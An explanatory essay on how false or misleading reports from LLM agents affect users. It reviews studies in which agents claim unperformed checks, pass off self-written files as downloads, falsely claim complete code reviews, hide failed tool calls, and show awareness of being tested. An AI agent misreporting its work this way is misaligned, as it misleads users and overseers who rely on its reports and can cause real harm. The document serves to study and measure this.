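# How Hallucinated and Misleading Outputs from LLM Agents Affect the People Who Act on Them

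## What LLM agents are, and what it means to rely on one

A large language model, or LLM, is a computer program trained on very large collections of writing to produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. An LLM agent is a system built on an LLM. It plans steps, uses tools such as a web browser, acts on a person's behalf and reports back. Agents search for information, write software, fill in forms and buy things. Some of their reports are false or misleading, and the person who reads one has often seen none of the work behind it.

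Companies and consumers already use agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned agents from booking flights for its customers, which suggests that some people use agents to buy tickets.

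### From chatbot to agent

Suppose that on a Wednesday a user asks for two tickets to the city museum for "next Saturday". She also asks when the museum opens, because she has a train at noon. A chatbot without tools can only reply with text. It may explain how to buy tickets and state an opening time, but she still has to find the website, choose the date and pay. While doing so, she will probably see the real opening hours, even if she isn't looking for them.

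An agent buys the museum tickets for the user. The model first drafts a plan: find the museum's website, read the opening hours, open the ticket page, choose the date, fill in the form, pay, and report. It then issues a tool call, which is a short structured instruction such as "open this page" or "click this button". Ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then issues the next call. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this cycle as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. The cycle repeats until the tickets are in the user's inbox. The agent then reports that it has paid for two tickets for Saturday the 12th and that the museum opens at 11:00.

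Researchers disagree about where chatbots end and agents begin. Staufer and colleagues set conditions for including a product in their index, without settling the definition. A product had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, change something outside the conversation, and handle loosely worded tasks. The 30 products that qualified include chat applications with added tools (ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code), browsers that operate websites (Perplexity Comet), and platforms on which companies automate office work.

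Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of the research, write the cycle out formally. In their model the agent cannot observe the true state of the world, *s*. It maintains a "belief state", *b*, which is its internal picture of the world so far. At each step *t* it forms a plan *p* from that picture and the user's goal *g*, and then turns the plan into an action *a*:

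*p*ₜ = Φ(*b*ₜ, *g*)

*a*ₜ = E(*b*ₜ, *p*ₜ)

The action may change the world, a partial observation comes back, and the agent updates *b* before the next round. The true state *s* appears in neither formula; it reaches the agent only through observations and feedback. Writing text counts as an action in this scheme, so the final report comes out of *b* as well. If *b* contains the wrong opening time, the report will too, and probably in the same tone as a correct one. (Words like "belief" and "plan" are shorthand for computation here. Staufer and colleagues attach the same warning to their own vocabulary.)

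Many products also show the user a trace, a record of the steps, actions and reasons behind the final report. For the museum errand, it might list the pages the agent opened, the date it entered in the form and a line or two on why it picked that ticket. These entries differ as evidence because a page request logged by the harness records something that happened, while a stated reason is more text from the model.

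How much the user sees before the agent pays depends on how independently it works. Staufer and colleagues draw on a scale that names five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. If she is an approver, the agent asks her before paying, and its question may include the date. If she is an observer, she gets only the report, and she may act on it just by leaving the booking alone and setting her alarm.

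### Hallucination, misleading output and deception

A hallucination is output that an agent presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the agent's inputs, tool results or actions. Lin and colleagues borrow a distinction from earlier research on text generation between factuality hallucinations, which contradict verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from what the user supplied. An agent can be unfaithful in more ways than a chatbot, because it can also misreport the pages it opened and the actions it took. Lin and colleagues add that an agent can go wrong while planning, acting, perceiving or remembering, and that an error at one step can carry over into later ones.

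Misleading output is a wider category, covering anything that leads a reader to a false belief, intentionally or not, even if every sentence in it is true. The museum errand can go wrong in four ways that show how these ideas differ.

An agent might report that a museum opens at 9:00 when it opens at 11:00. If 9:00 is only a plausible guess that appears on no page the agent read, the statement is both false and unsupported. ZME Science's *Why Trusting AI to Plan Your Vacation Could Be a Total Disaster* describes a similar case. ChatGPT gave Dana Yao, a traveller in Japan, 17:30 as the time of the last ropeway down from Mount Misen, but the ropeway had already closed and Yao was stuck at the top.

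The agent might instead give the correct time, 11:00, and say that it checked the museum's website when it never opened the site. The time came from the model's training data and happened to be right. This is a false report, meaning an untrue account of what the agent did, found or checked. A false report can do damage even when the fact attached to it is correct, because a user who is told that the agent checked has less reason to check for herself, and on another day the agent will give the same assurance with a wrong time.

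A third report correctly states that the agent bought two tickets for Saturday and that the museum opens at 11:00. But the user had asked on a Wednesday for tickets for "next Saturday", which can mean the 12th or the 19th. The agent assumed the 12th and left the assumption out of its report, while the user meant the 19th. The report is misleading even though its text contains no hallucination. Lin and colleagues would class the misreading as a hallucination, since their definition covers an agent's internal operations as well as its words. They suggest that agents ask the user when a request is vague. For the user, the classification matters less than the fact that she could verify every sentence in the report and still turn up a week late.

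Finally, the agent may open a travel site that lists the wrong hours and copy them exactly. The answer then matches its source but is still false. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens with a real case. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. Shao counts this as a hallucination, and it fits the definition above because the output is false and presented as fact. But catching it requires a different check from the one that catches an invented hour, because the source exists and agrees with the answer.

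A trace would help more in some of these cases than in others. A user could catch the invented hour, because no page in the trace lists 9:00, and the unopened website, because the trace shows no visit to it. A user who reads as far as the form would also see the assumed date. With the false travel site, the trace would show that the agent did visit a page that lists 9:00, so a careful reader might become more confident in the wrong time.

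None of the four requires an intention to deceive. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines deliberate deception strictly, as trying to make somebody believe what the deceiver takes to be false, in pursuit of a further goal. It contrasts this with "banal" deception, a term from the media scholar Simone Natale, in which the setting and people's own mental shortcuts lead them to false beliefs without any motive on the machine's part. In the paper's survey of 220 people, 54% reported oversimplified answers from ChatGPT and 42% reported outdated ones. Outright fabrication was a separate category, so what users experience as deceptive is often closer to leaving out information, such as a date, than to inventing it.

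Zhan and colleagues hold that LLMs lack the capacities that deliberate deception needs. That is open to dispute, but the user cannot settle it by reading the output, because an accidental falsehood and a deliberate one may be worded identically. Intent would matter more to someone who investigates afterwards, because a system that aims to deceive might also shape its trace to fit the story, while an accidental error is more likely to leave contradictions.

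### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on an output, while trust is an attitude that may or may not lead to reliance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, make this distinction because actions can be observed and measured. They had 77 participants complete three tasks, including planning a trip, using a chatbot with plausible errors planted in its answers. They measured overreliance by how much the planted errors influenced participants' final submissions, regardless of what participants thought of the chatbot.

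An output can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes:

| | The user accepts the output | The user rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** (the agent reports 11:00) | Appropriate reliance: she arrives at 11:00 | Underreliance: she decides that museums open earlier and arrives at 9:00 |
| **The output is wrong** (the agent reports 9:00) | Overreliance: she arrives at 9:00 and finds the door locked | Appropriate rejection: she looks up the hours and arrives at 11:00 |

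Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Some researchers define overreliance more strictly. Liu and colleagues quote an older definition under which the person must also have been able to make a better choice alone. If the user would have guessed 9:00 anyway, accepting the agent's incorrect answer of 9:00 leaves her no worse off, so it does not count as overreliance under the stricter definition.

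The table also doesn't show how the user reached her decision. A user who looks up a correct time before accepting it is in the same cell as one who accepts it unread, but only the first has any protection when the agent is wrong. A report also contains more than one claim, and the user may accept the opening time, doubt the price and never think about the date. Checking everything would protect her, but it would take much of the time she wanted the agent to save.

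Psychologists and engineers were studying this problem in cockpits and industrial control rooms long before language models existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves the human operator with the nearly impossible job of watching a system that rarely fails and taking over when it does. Even highly motivated people, she wrote, cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators who have not been running the plant also lack a current sense of its state, which manual operators would acquire by arriving a quarter to half an hour before their shift. Later researchers called this the "out of the loop" problem, and called the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output automation bias. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, measured that bias in 80 students who performed simulated flight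 tasks, some with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate. But they did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the term to users of AI systems, and Conti and Romeo (2025) review the research on automation bias in AI-assisted decisions.

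Skitka's students also show why trust is a poor measure of reliance. The aid announced 94% of events, and the students who used it estimated about 81%, but they still went along with most of its mistakes. A questionnaire alone would have made them seem fairly sceptical. Similarly, Zhan and colleagues find that ChatGPT users describe themselves as more careful after a misleading answer, which is good evidence about their attitudes but weaker evidence about what they do with the next answer.

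### From error to harm

Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, while agents can also cause harm directly. If the agent buys museum tickets for the wrong Saturday, the money is spent before the user reads the agent's report. The report then affects whether she notices the mistake while she can still exchange the tickets or finds out at the museum entrance.

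For a false or misleading report to hurt her, she has to believe it, or at least not doubt it enough to look further. She then has to act on it, which may only mean leaving the booking as it stands. Finally, she has to not discover the error in time, whether from the confirmation email with the date in it, from a friend who knows the museum, or by checking again herself. Yao did discover the error on Mount Misen, but only by finding the ropeway already closed.

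An error in an agent's report harms someone only if that person believes it, acts on it and does not get a correction in time. An agent could therefore make many errors and harm few people, if its users catch the errors or have no reason to act on them. It could also do considerable harm with very few errors, if users have stopped checking its work because it has long been reliable. Assessing harm therefore requires knowing how often people act on uncorrected errors, and who those people are, as well as the error rate.

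## How agents come to give false accounts of their work

An agent may take dozens of steps between the user's request and the final report, and a mistake at any step can end up in the report. Some mistakes produce no error message, so the agent continues, later steps build on the mistake, and the user reads an internally consistent report.

### Where errors enter a run

Lin and colleagues sort agent hallucinations into five types by where they arise: reasoning, execution (choosing and calling tools), perception, memory, and communication between agents. Most of their examples are everyday errands.

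An agent can misunderstand a request from the start. In one example, a user asks for a restaurant suitable for a meal with elderly relatives, and the agent recommends Spicy World, which specialises in very spicy crayfish. Vague wording can cause such errors, and so can a long request, because agents sometimes rely on the most recent text and lose earlier information.

In one planning example, a user wants a picnic for ten with a food budget of 500 yuan. The agent's plan includes choosing a venue and buying the food but not adding up the cost. This kind of error is hard to spot afterwards because no step fails. The trace would show two successful steps, and the user would have to notice that a third was missing.

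Agents can also make mistakes when they call tools. In one example, an agent planning a trip to Kyoto calls "get kyoto travel info", which doesn't exist, instead of the real tool, "recommend tourist spots". Calling a made-up tool usually returns an error, which gives the agent a chance to recover. It is worse if the agent carries on as though the call had worked. Lin and colleagues define execution hallucinations as claims to have completed a step that never happened.

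An agent can also misread the output of a tool that worked properly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran Biome, a program that checks code for problems, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line gave the number of files and showed that Biome had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean," but the line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

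Agents can also give false accounts because of problems with memory. Lin and colleagues imagine a calendar with a project meeting at 10:00 today and a customer meeting at 13:00 tomorrow. When the user asks for tomorrow's schedule, the agent lists both meetings. On long tasks, agents also condense their own history into summaries, which can omit details such as whether a fix has been tested.

Even if all of this goes well, the agent can misdescribe the work at the end. Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a software developer challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent then conceded. Of the 339 claims they classified, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the developer's pull request (a proposal to add changes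 to a project) was still out of date.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026), on papers written by AI research agents, distinguishes fabricated numbers from misattributed ones. A fabricated number is one that no experiment produced, while a misattributed number comes from a real experiment but is reported under the wrong experiment, metric or run. Someone who searches the logs for a misattributed number will find it, and may stop checking before noticing the error.

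### How an early error reaches the final report

In the formal model that Lin and colleagues use, the agent revises its belief state *b* after every action:

*b*ₜ₊₁ = L(*b*ₜ, *m*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁)

Here *m* is the agent's memory, *a* its last action, *r* the feedback and *o* the new observation. The new belief state depends partly on the old one, so a wrong entry can persist until something contradicts it and the agent registers the contradiction. In these equations, the observation itself depends on both the true state of the world and what the agent already believes.

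In the museum errand, once the agent has taken "next Saturday" to mean the 12th, it looks up the opening hours for the 12th, picks the 12th on the form and receives a confirmation for the 12th. These results agree only because they all follow from the same assumption, so their agreement isn't evidence that the date is right.

Sometimes the screen plainly contradicts what the agent assumes. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to message two employees about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click fails and the screen still shows the chat with Mike. The agent assumes that the click worked and sends Mark's password to Mike. If it then reported that it had notified both employees, the report would be false but would match its belief state.

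Agents can also fabricate the evidence that their later steps rely on. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* that when some agents could not download a document, they wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were the original. A user who looked in the folder would find a file whose contents supported the agent's report.

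When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a single error spreads through such a group. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the error in round *t*. Then

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The product runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. β is the chance that an agent adopts the error after reading one message that contains it, and δ is the chance per round that an agent drops it. Xie and colleagues planted an error in groups of agents and fitted the model to its spread. For a group without a central coordinator, they got β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With those values, an agent that reads three others, all repeating the error, has a 1 − 0.63³ = 75% chance of adopting it in one round. Once the agent has adopted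 the error, it has a 2.5% chance per round of dropping it. By the end, about 98% of the agents relied on the error. To a user, this would look like agreement among many agents, although they had all got the claim from one source.

### What agents do when a task cannot be done

Zhang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both tested agents in situations where the correct response was often to stop and admit a problem.

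Zhang and colleagues ran agents in six existing test environments, including simulated websites, office software and code repositories. They looked for moments when an agent had enough information to act correctly but was likely to go wrong, and saved each one as a snapshot containing the instructions, the history and the current screen. They then had thirteen models produce only the next action, and used another model, o4-mini, to judge whether that action was faithful to the snapshot, hallucinated or somewhere in between.

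Overall, the models hallucinated at between 26% and 44% of these decision points, but the rates varied widely between situations. GPT-4o almost never hallucinated in snapshots with pop-up distractions, but it did so in 59.3% of snapshots with an unachievable goal, such as filling in a field that doesn't exist. In another snapshot, the agent has asked a simulated colleague for a list of meeting participants, and the colleague asks which department organised the meeting. DeepSeek's model answered Engineering, although it had no information about this, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user.

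These rates apply to single decisions that the researchers picked because they were risky, so they don't measure how often whole runs go wrong. Small gaps between models also mean little, since o4-mini's labels matched those of human annotators on only about 76% of a 160-item sample. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are now out of date.

Guo and colleagues tested 11 models on 200 tasks, each with a built-in obstacle, and checked whether the agent told the user about the obstacle in its final report.

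| Obstacle | What the rate counts | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot open the file | No mention of the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the needed information | No mention of the gap | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is nearby | Undisclosed use of the other file | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| The agent has no download tool | No mention of the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0–97.5% |
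| | Passing off an invented file as the download | 22.3% | 5.0–42.5% |
| The requested file does not exist online | No mention of the failure | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |
| | Passing off an invented file as the download | 45.0% | 0–70.0% |

Guo and colleagues count upward deception whenever Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(τ, *g*), where *R* is the final report, τ is the full record, and Φ is 1 if the goal *g* appears to have been met and 0 if not. In other words, the report looks like a success and the record shows a failure. This definition doesn't require intent, although the word "deceivers" in the title suggests it. Still, some logs clearly recorded the failure before the agent reported success. One contains the line "Dose found: None", after which the agent gave the user a specific dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner.

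The wording of the request strongly affected how often the models left failures unreported. Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, which gave the model no option for saying that it couldn't open a file. When Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement for three models, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek's model, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. In a separate test, explicit instructions not to guess and to report any problem lowered the rates for the same three models to between 25% and 50%, so users who give such instructions still can't rely on the models to report every failure.

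### Why training can favour a complete-looking answer

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, and any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and guessing would score better only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Training or choosing models by the first kind of score therefore favours guessing.

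AA-Omniscience is a benchmark that rewards models for acknowledging uncertainty. According to Aigazine, GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, answered about 50% of the benchmark's questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of almost 89%. The 89% may cover only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, since the two figures add up to more than 100%. If so, the model gave wrong answers to about 45 of every hundred questions and declined to answer five or six.

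Human raters can create a similar pressure. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) review the earlier research in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Hosking and colleagues (2024) found that raters can judge answers to be more factual just because their tone is assertive. Lang and colleagues (2024) showed that raters who see only part of what a system did can overestimate its success. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback can make models more convincing without making them correspondingly more correct.

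Agents add a further problem, because their training often gives one score to an entire run. Suppose an agent has to review forty files but reads only twenty-five and writes a confident summary. If the grader sees only the summary, this run may score as high as a complete one, and higher than a run that ends by admitting that fifteen files are left. The problem may hardly arise on short tasks, where doing the work is about as easy as claiming to have done it. The difference in effort grows as tasks get longer, because the agent can still claim to have finished in one sentence.

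Smyth and colleagues offer two possible explanations for how this produces false reports. The grader may be unable to distinguish finished work from work that only sounds finished, so training rewards both. Or models could finish every training task, so a model that learned to claim completion looked the same as one that learned to complete tasks. The first explanation would call for graders that inspect the record, and the second for training tasks that agents can't always finish. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether either pressure causes overclaiming. They note that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, and that it responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure.

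Such training may help more in some situations than in others. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 against deception, and in the tests by Guo and colleagues it disclosed the problem every time the requested file did not exist online. But when it could not open a local file, it failed to mention this in 62.5% of cases. Guo and colleagues suggest that tool failures go unreported partly because they often reach the agent as just one more line of text. Nothing forces the agent to treat "file not found" as a reason to stop.

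### How often current agents misreport their work

The best figure from ordinary work comes from Yang and colleagues, who drew a random sample of conversations between developers and coding agents and checked 435 reports against the agents' records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports. "Unfaithful" covers claims that go beyond the evidence as well as claims that contradict it, so a single overstatement in an otherwise accurate report is enough for it to count. Some of these claims will have been harmless. In the cases that developers challenged, resolving the problem took a median of three further messages from the developer and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent activity.

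Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models the more demanding job of reviewing collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service, and used the tool calls to check which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one distinctive line from it. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

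| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a full review falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two of five scenarios) | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |

Grok usually didn't mention the gap in its review, whereas the Claude models tended either to admit it or to deny it. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. The researchers designed all five scenarios to make thorough review difficult, so these results may not hold for simpler tasks.

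The developers' own numbers are often much lower. Developers describe a model's tests and risks in a document called a system card. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a reading of Anthropic's system card by the consultancy Digital Applied, cites a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Fable 5, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Smyth and colleagues found that Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39% of its runs. Both figures can be right because they cover different statements about different tasks. Progress also varies across Anthropic's models. Anthropic describes hallucination in Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 but calls Mythos 5.1 "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models".

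The main source on OpenAI's models is the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke dishonesty, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to acknowledge this ten times as often. Both comparisons come from difficult conditions, and OpenAI warns that the underlying rates don't describe normal use. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and used a monitor to flag misaligned behaviour. Astra received low-severity flags on 13.62% of tasks and serious flags on 0.063%, compared with 19.46% and 0.135% for Sol. Overclaiming success is usually rated low-severity, but so is other misaligned behaviour, so the 13.62% figure doesn't measure how often Astra gave false reports.

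Astra's improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested in about half of Apollo's samples, so Apollo cautioned against reading much into the low rates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

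### Why rarer errors need not mean safer use

Suppose checking a report takes five minutes and catches any error, while a missed error takes a hundred minutes to fix. Checking then saves time if more than one report in twenty is wrong. With an agent that is wrong 20% of the time, a sensible user checks every report and misses no errors. With a better agent that is wrong 4% of the time, the same user stops checking and misses four errors in every hundred reports, so she misses more errors with the better agent.

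She is still better off by her own accounting, because she now loses an average of four minutes per report to uncaught errors and used to spend five on checking. That may not hold if somebody else bears the loss, such as a patient or a client, or if she has underestimated how bad the worst errors can be. The example also assumes that she could keep checking well if she chose to, which is optimistic given what Bainbridge wrote about watching a system that rarely fails. How much real users cut back their checking as errors become rarer is an empirical question.

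The remaining errors may also be harder to find, because if training removes the mistakes that graders notice, those they overlook will make up a larger share of what is left. Some are already hard to catch even with the records of an agent's work, which a user who sees only the report doesn't have. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both the agents' reports and the records of their work, and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It flagged about 60% of those the researchers had identified.

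## Three views of what false outputs do to people

Researchers broadly agree that people sometimes act on wrong outputs from AI systems. They disagree about why, and therefore about how much it matters and what would help. Some hold that people accept fluent text by default. Others hold that people check when it seems worth the effort, and are often right not to check. A third group blames what systems show their users. Few researchers hold only one of these views, and the fullest statement of the default-acceptance view also contains much of the argument for better presentation.

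### Acceptance by default

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that language models state invented facts in the same fluent, often confident language as true ones. Citations, tidy structure and assertive phrasing suggest expertise, and readers take unhedged statements as a sign of certainty. So readers who judge claims by how they sound will tend to accept false ones along with true ones.

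The argument also assumes that people have limited time and mental capacity. When a task demands more than they can process, they may rely on the model's answer without checking it properly. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, this can happen even to people who aren't particularly inclined to trust the system.

Finally, people are poor at predicting where a model will fail. They see it succeed at one task and expect it to succeed at another that looks similar to them but is different for the model. A system that will answer questions about almost anything can also create an "illusion of universal competence". If all three premises hold, a user whose agent reports a wrong opening time will usually plan a visit around it, without ever having decided to take that risk.

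Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, go further by adding a third system to the two that psychologists often use to describe thinking. System 1 is fast and intuitive. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and takes over when a person senses conflict or uncertainty. System 3 is the artificial reasoning that people now consult outside their own heads. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting System 3's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator, where the person hands over one defined piece of work and still directs the rest.

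On this view, a fluent, confident answer weakens the doubt that would normally make people stop and think, so it never occurs to them to check the answer. They may even come to regard the system's reasoning as their own, which would leave them little reason to revisit it.

In three experiments with 1,372 people, participants who consulted an assistant usually adopted its answer when it was wrong. The experiments show this behaviour more clearly than they explain it. Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender whenever a participant consulted the assistant, got a wrong answer and followed it. That would include participants who tried to check the answer and failed, or who decided that the puzzle wasn't worth the effort. Shaw and Nave also grant that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system that is right more often can be the best policy.

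Ibrahim and colleagues answer two objections that bear on agents. The first is that overreliance may be rare, because the documented harms are mostly isolated cases. They reply that researchers lack good ways to measure overreliance in open-ended conversations, so the shortage of evidence proves little. This reply is fair, but it leaves the size of the problem unknown. The second objection is that better models will shrink the problem. They reply that errors become harder to detect as models improve.

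### Selective checking

The opposing view begins with the observation that checking costs something and often finds nothing. Let *p* be the chance that an output contains an error, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss if the error goes through and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the user's expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, she pays *c* and still loses *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* on average, because some errors slip past her. Checking therefore pays when

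*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that 2% of an agent's reports are wrong, and that checking a report takes $10 worth of the user's time and finds 40% of errors. If a missed error costs $500, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.4 × $500 = $4, which is less than the time it takes. If a missed error costs $5,000, the check is worth $40 and is justified. The check breaks even when a missed error costs $1,250.

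If a user receives a hundred reports with $500 at stake in each and checks none of them, she will accept about two wrong ones and lose $1,000. If she checks all of them, she will spend $1,000 on checking and still lose about $600 to errors she doesn't find. Not checking therefore leaves her about $600 better off, even though a researcher who counted only accepted errors would conclude that she overrelied more when she didn't check.

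Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this kind of reasoning into the definition of reliance. The usual definition, with its four outcomes, judges each choice by how it turned out. They look instead at how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree:

γ = Pr[*a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ]

Here *y*ᴴ is the answer the person would give alone, *y*ᴬᴵ is the AI's answer and *a* is the final choice. A person overrelies if her γ is higher than that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information and maximizes expected payoff, so accepting one wrong answer doesn't make her overreliant.

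The framework then divides the loss from poor reliance into two parts. "Reliance loss" comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and "discrimination loss" comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Someone who should follow the AI in 70% of disagreements can follow it exactly that often and still do badly by choosing the wrong 70%. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. They found that participants followed the AI too often but lost little by doing so. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If this is common, advice to trust AI less will not address most of the loss.

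The framework assumes that people form their own answer before they see the AI's. That assumption fits someone answering an exam question better than someone sending an agent to find opening hours, who uses the agent to avoid looking them up. It also excludes cognitive surrender almost by definition, because a person who surrenders has barely formed an answer of her own.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people weigh effort against reward when deciding whether to rely on an AI. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money, and when the explanation made the AI's mistake easier to see. In the last study, people gave up some pay for explanations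 that were easier to understand. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice, though they allow that people may make it subconsciously.

These results show that people respond to incentives, but people could check more when the bonus goes up and still check far too little. The mazes were also low-stakes puzzles with a single right answer, and they came with ideal explanations, which users of real agents rarely get.

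Some people describe habits that roughly match the rule. In the interviews and written answers behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants decided whether to verify based on how a mistake might affect them. One reported checking more when an error would have a greater impact, when they knew less about the topic, and when the answer looked less logical. But 11% did not verify at all, and people may overstate how much they check when they talk to researchers.

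Checking can also be excessive. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave language models, rather than people, 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator. In 32 of them, the best choice was not to test. In one of these, the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models paid for it. For people, the effort of checking adds up over a day of small requests, and *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that researchers have studied this less than checking in medicine or law. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) teaches students to match their checking to each tool's record of failure, which for AI-generated references means checking every one.

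### Where the checking rule fails

The rule leads to good decisions only when the user's numbers are roughly right. Suppose the true error rate is 2% but the user believes it is 0.1%. With $5,000 at stake, she applies the rule correctly, values the check at 0.001 × 0.4 × $5,000 = $2, and skips it, although it is worth $40.

Fluent output makes this mistake easy to make. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* verified answers only if they seemed wrong or unclear, and another relied on gut feeling when an answer seemed strange. Both judged how likely an answer was to be wrong (*p*) by how it looked. That works for a strange suggestion, such as serving crayfish to elderly relatives, but not for a wrong opening time that looks plausible. An agent's false claim to have checked the museum's website would also lower their estimate of *p*.

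People can also misjudge *d*. A user may assume that reading through a report will catch 40% of errors when it catches only 5%, because a sentence with a wrong date looks like any other. With $5,000 at stake, the read-through is then worth $5, less than the $10 it costs. She may also act on the report with more confidence than if she hadn't read it.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) saw a version of this in *When Should Users Check?*, where eight people each supervised agents on five tasks. In three trials with the cooking game Overcooked, participants noticed the result was wrong and went back through the steps, but failed to identify the first error. The agent had carried on after its mistake, and they had expected it to correct itself later.

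Experience corrects these estimates only for errors that users discover. A user who never notices the silent errors in her agent's reports will keep lowering her estimate of *p* and will check less and less.

### Better presentation

On the presentation view, people may misjudge *p* and *d* because the system gives them poor material to judge from. Proponents argue that people could catch many errors, but that current products hide the evidence or show it too late. They therefore think changing the display would do more good than asking users to be vigilant.

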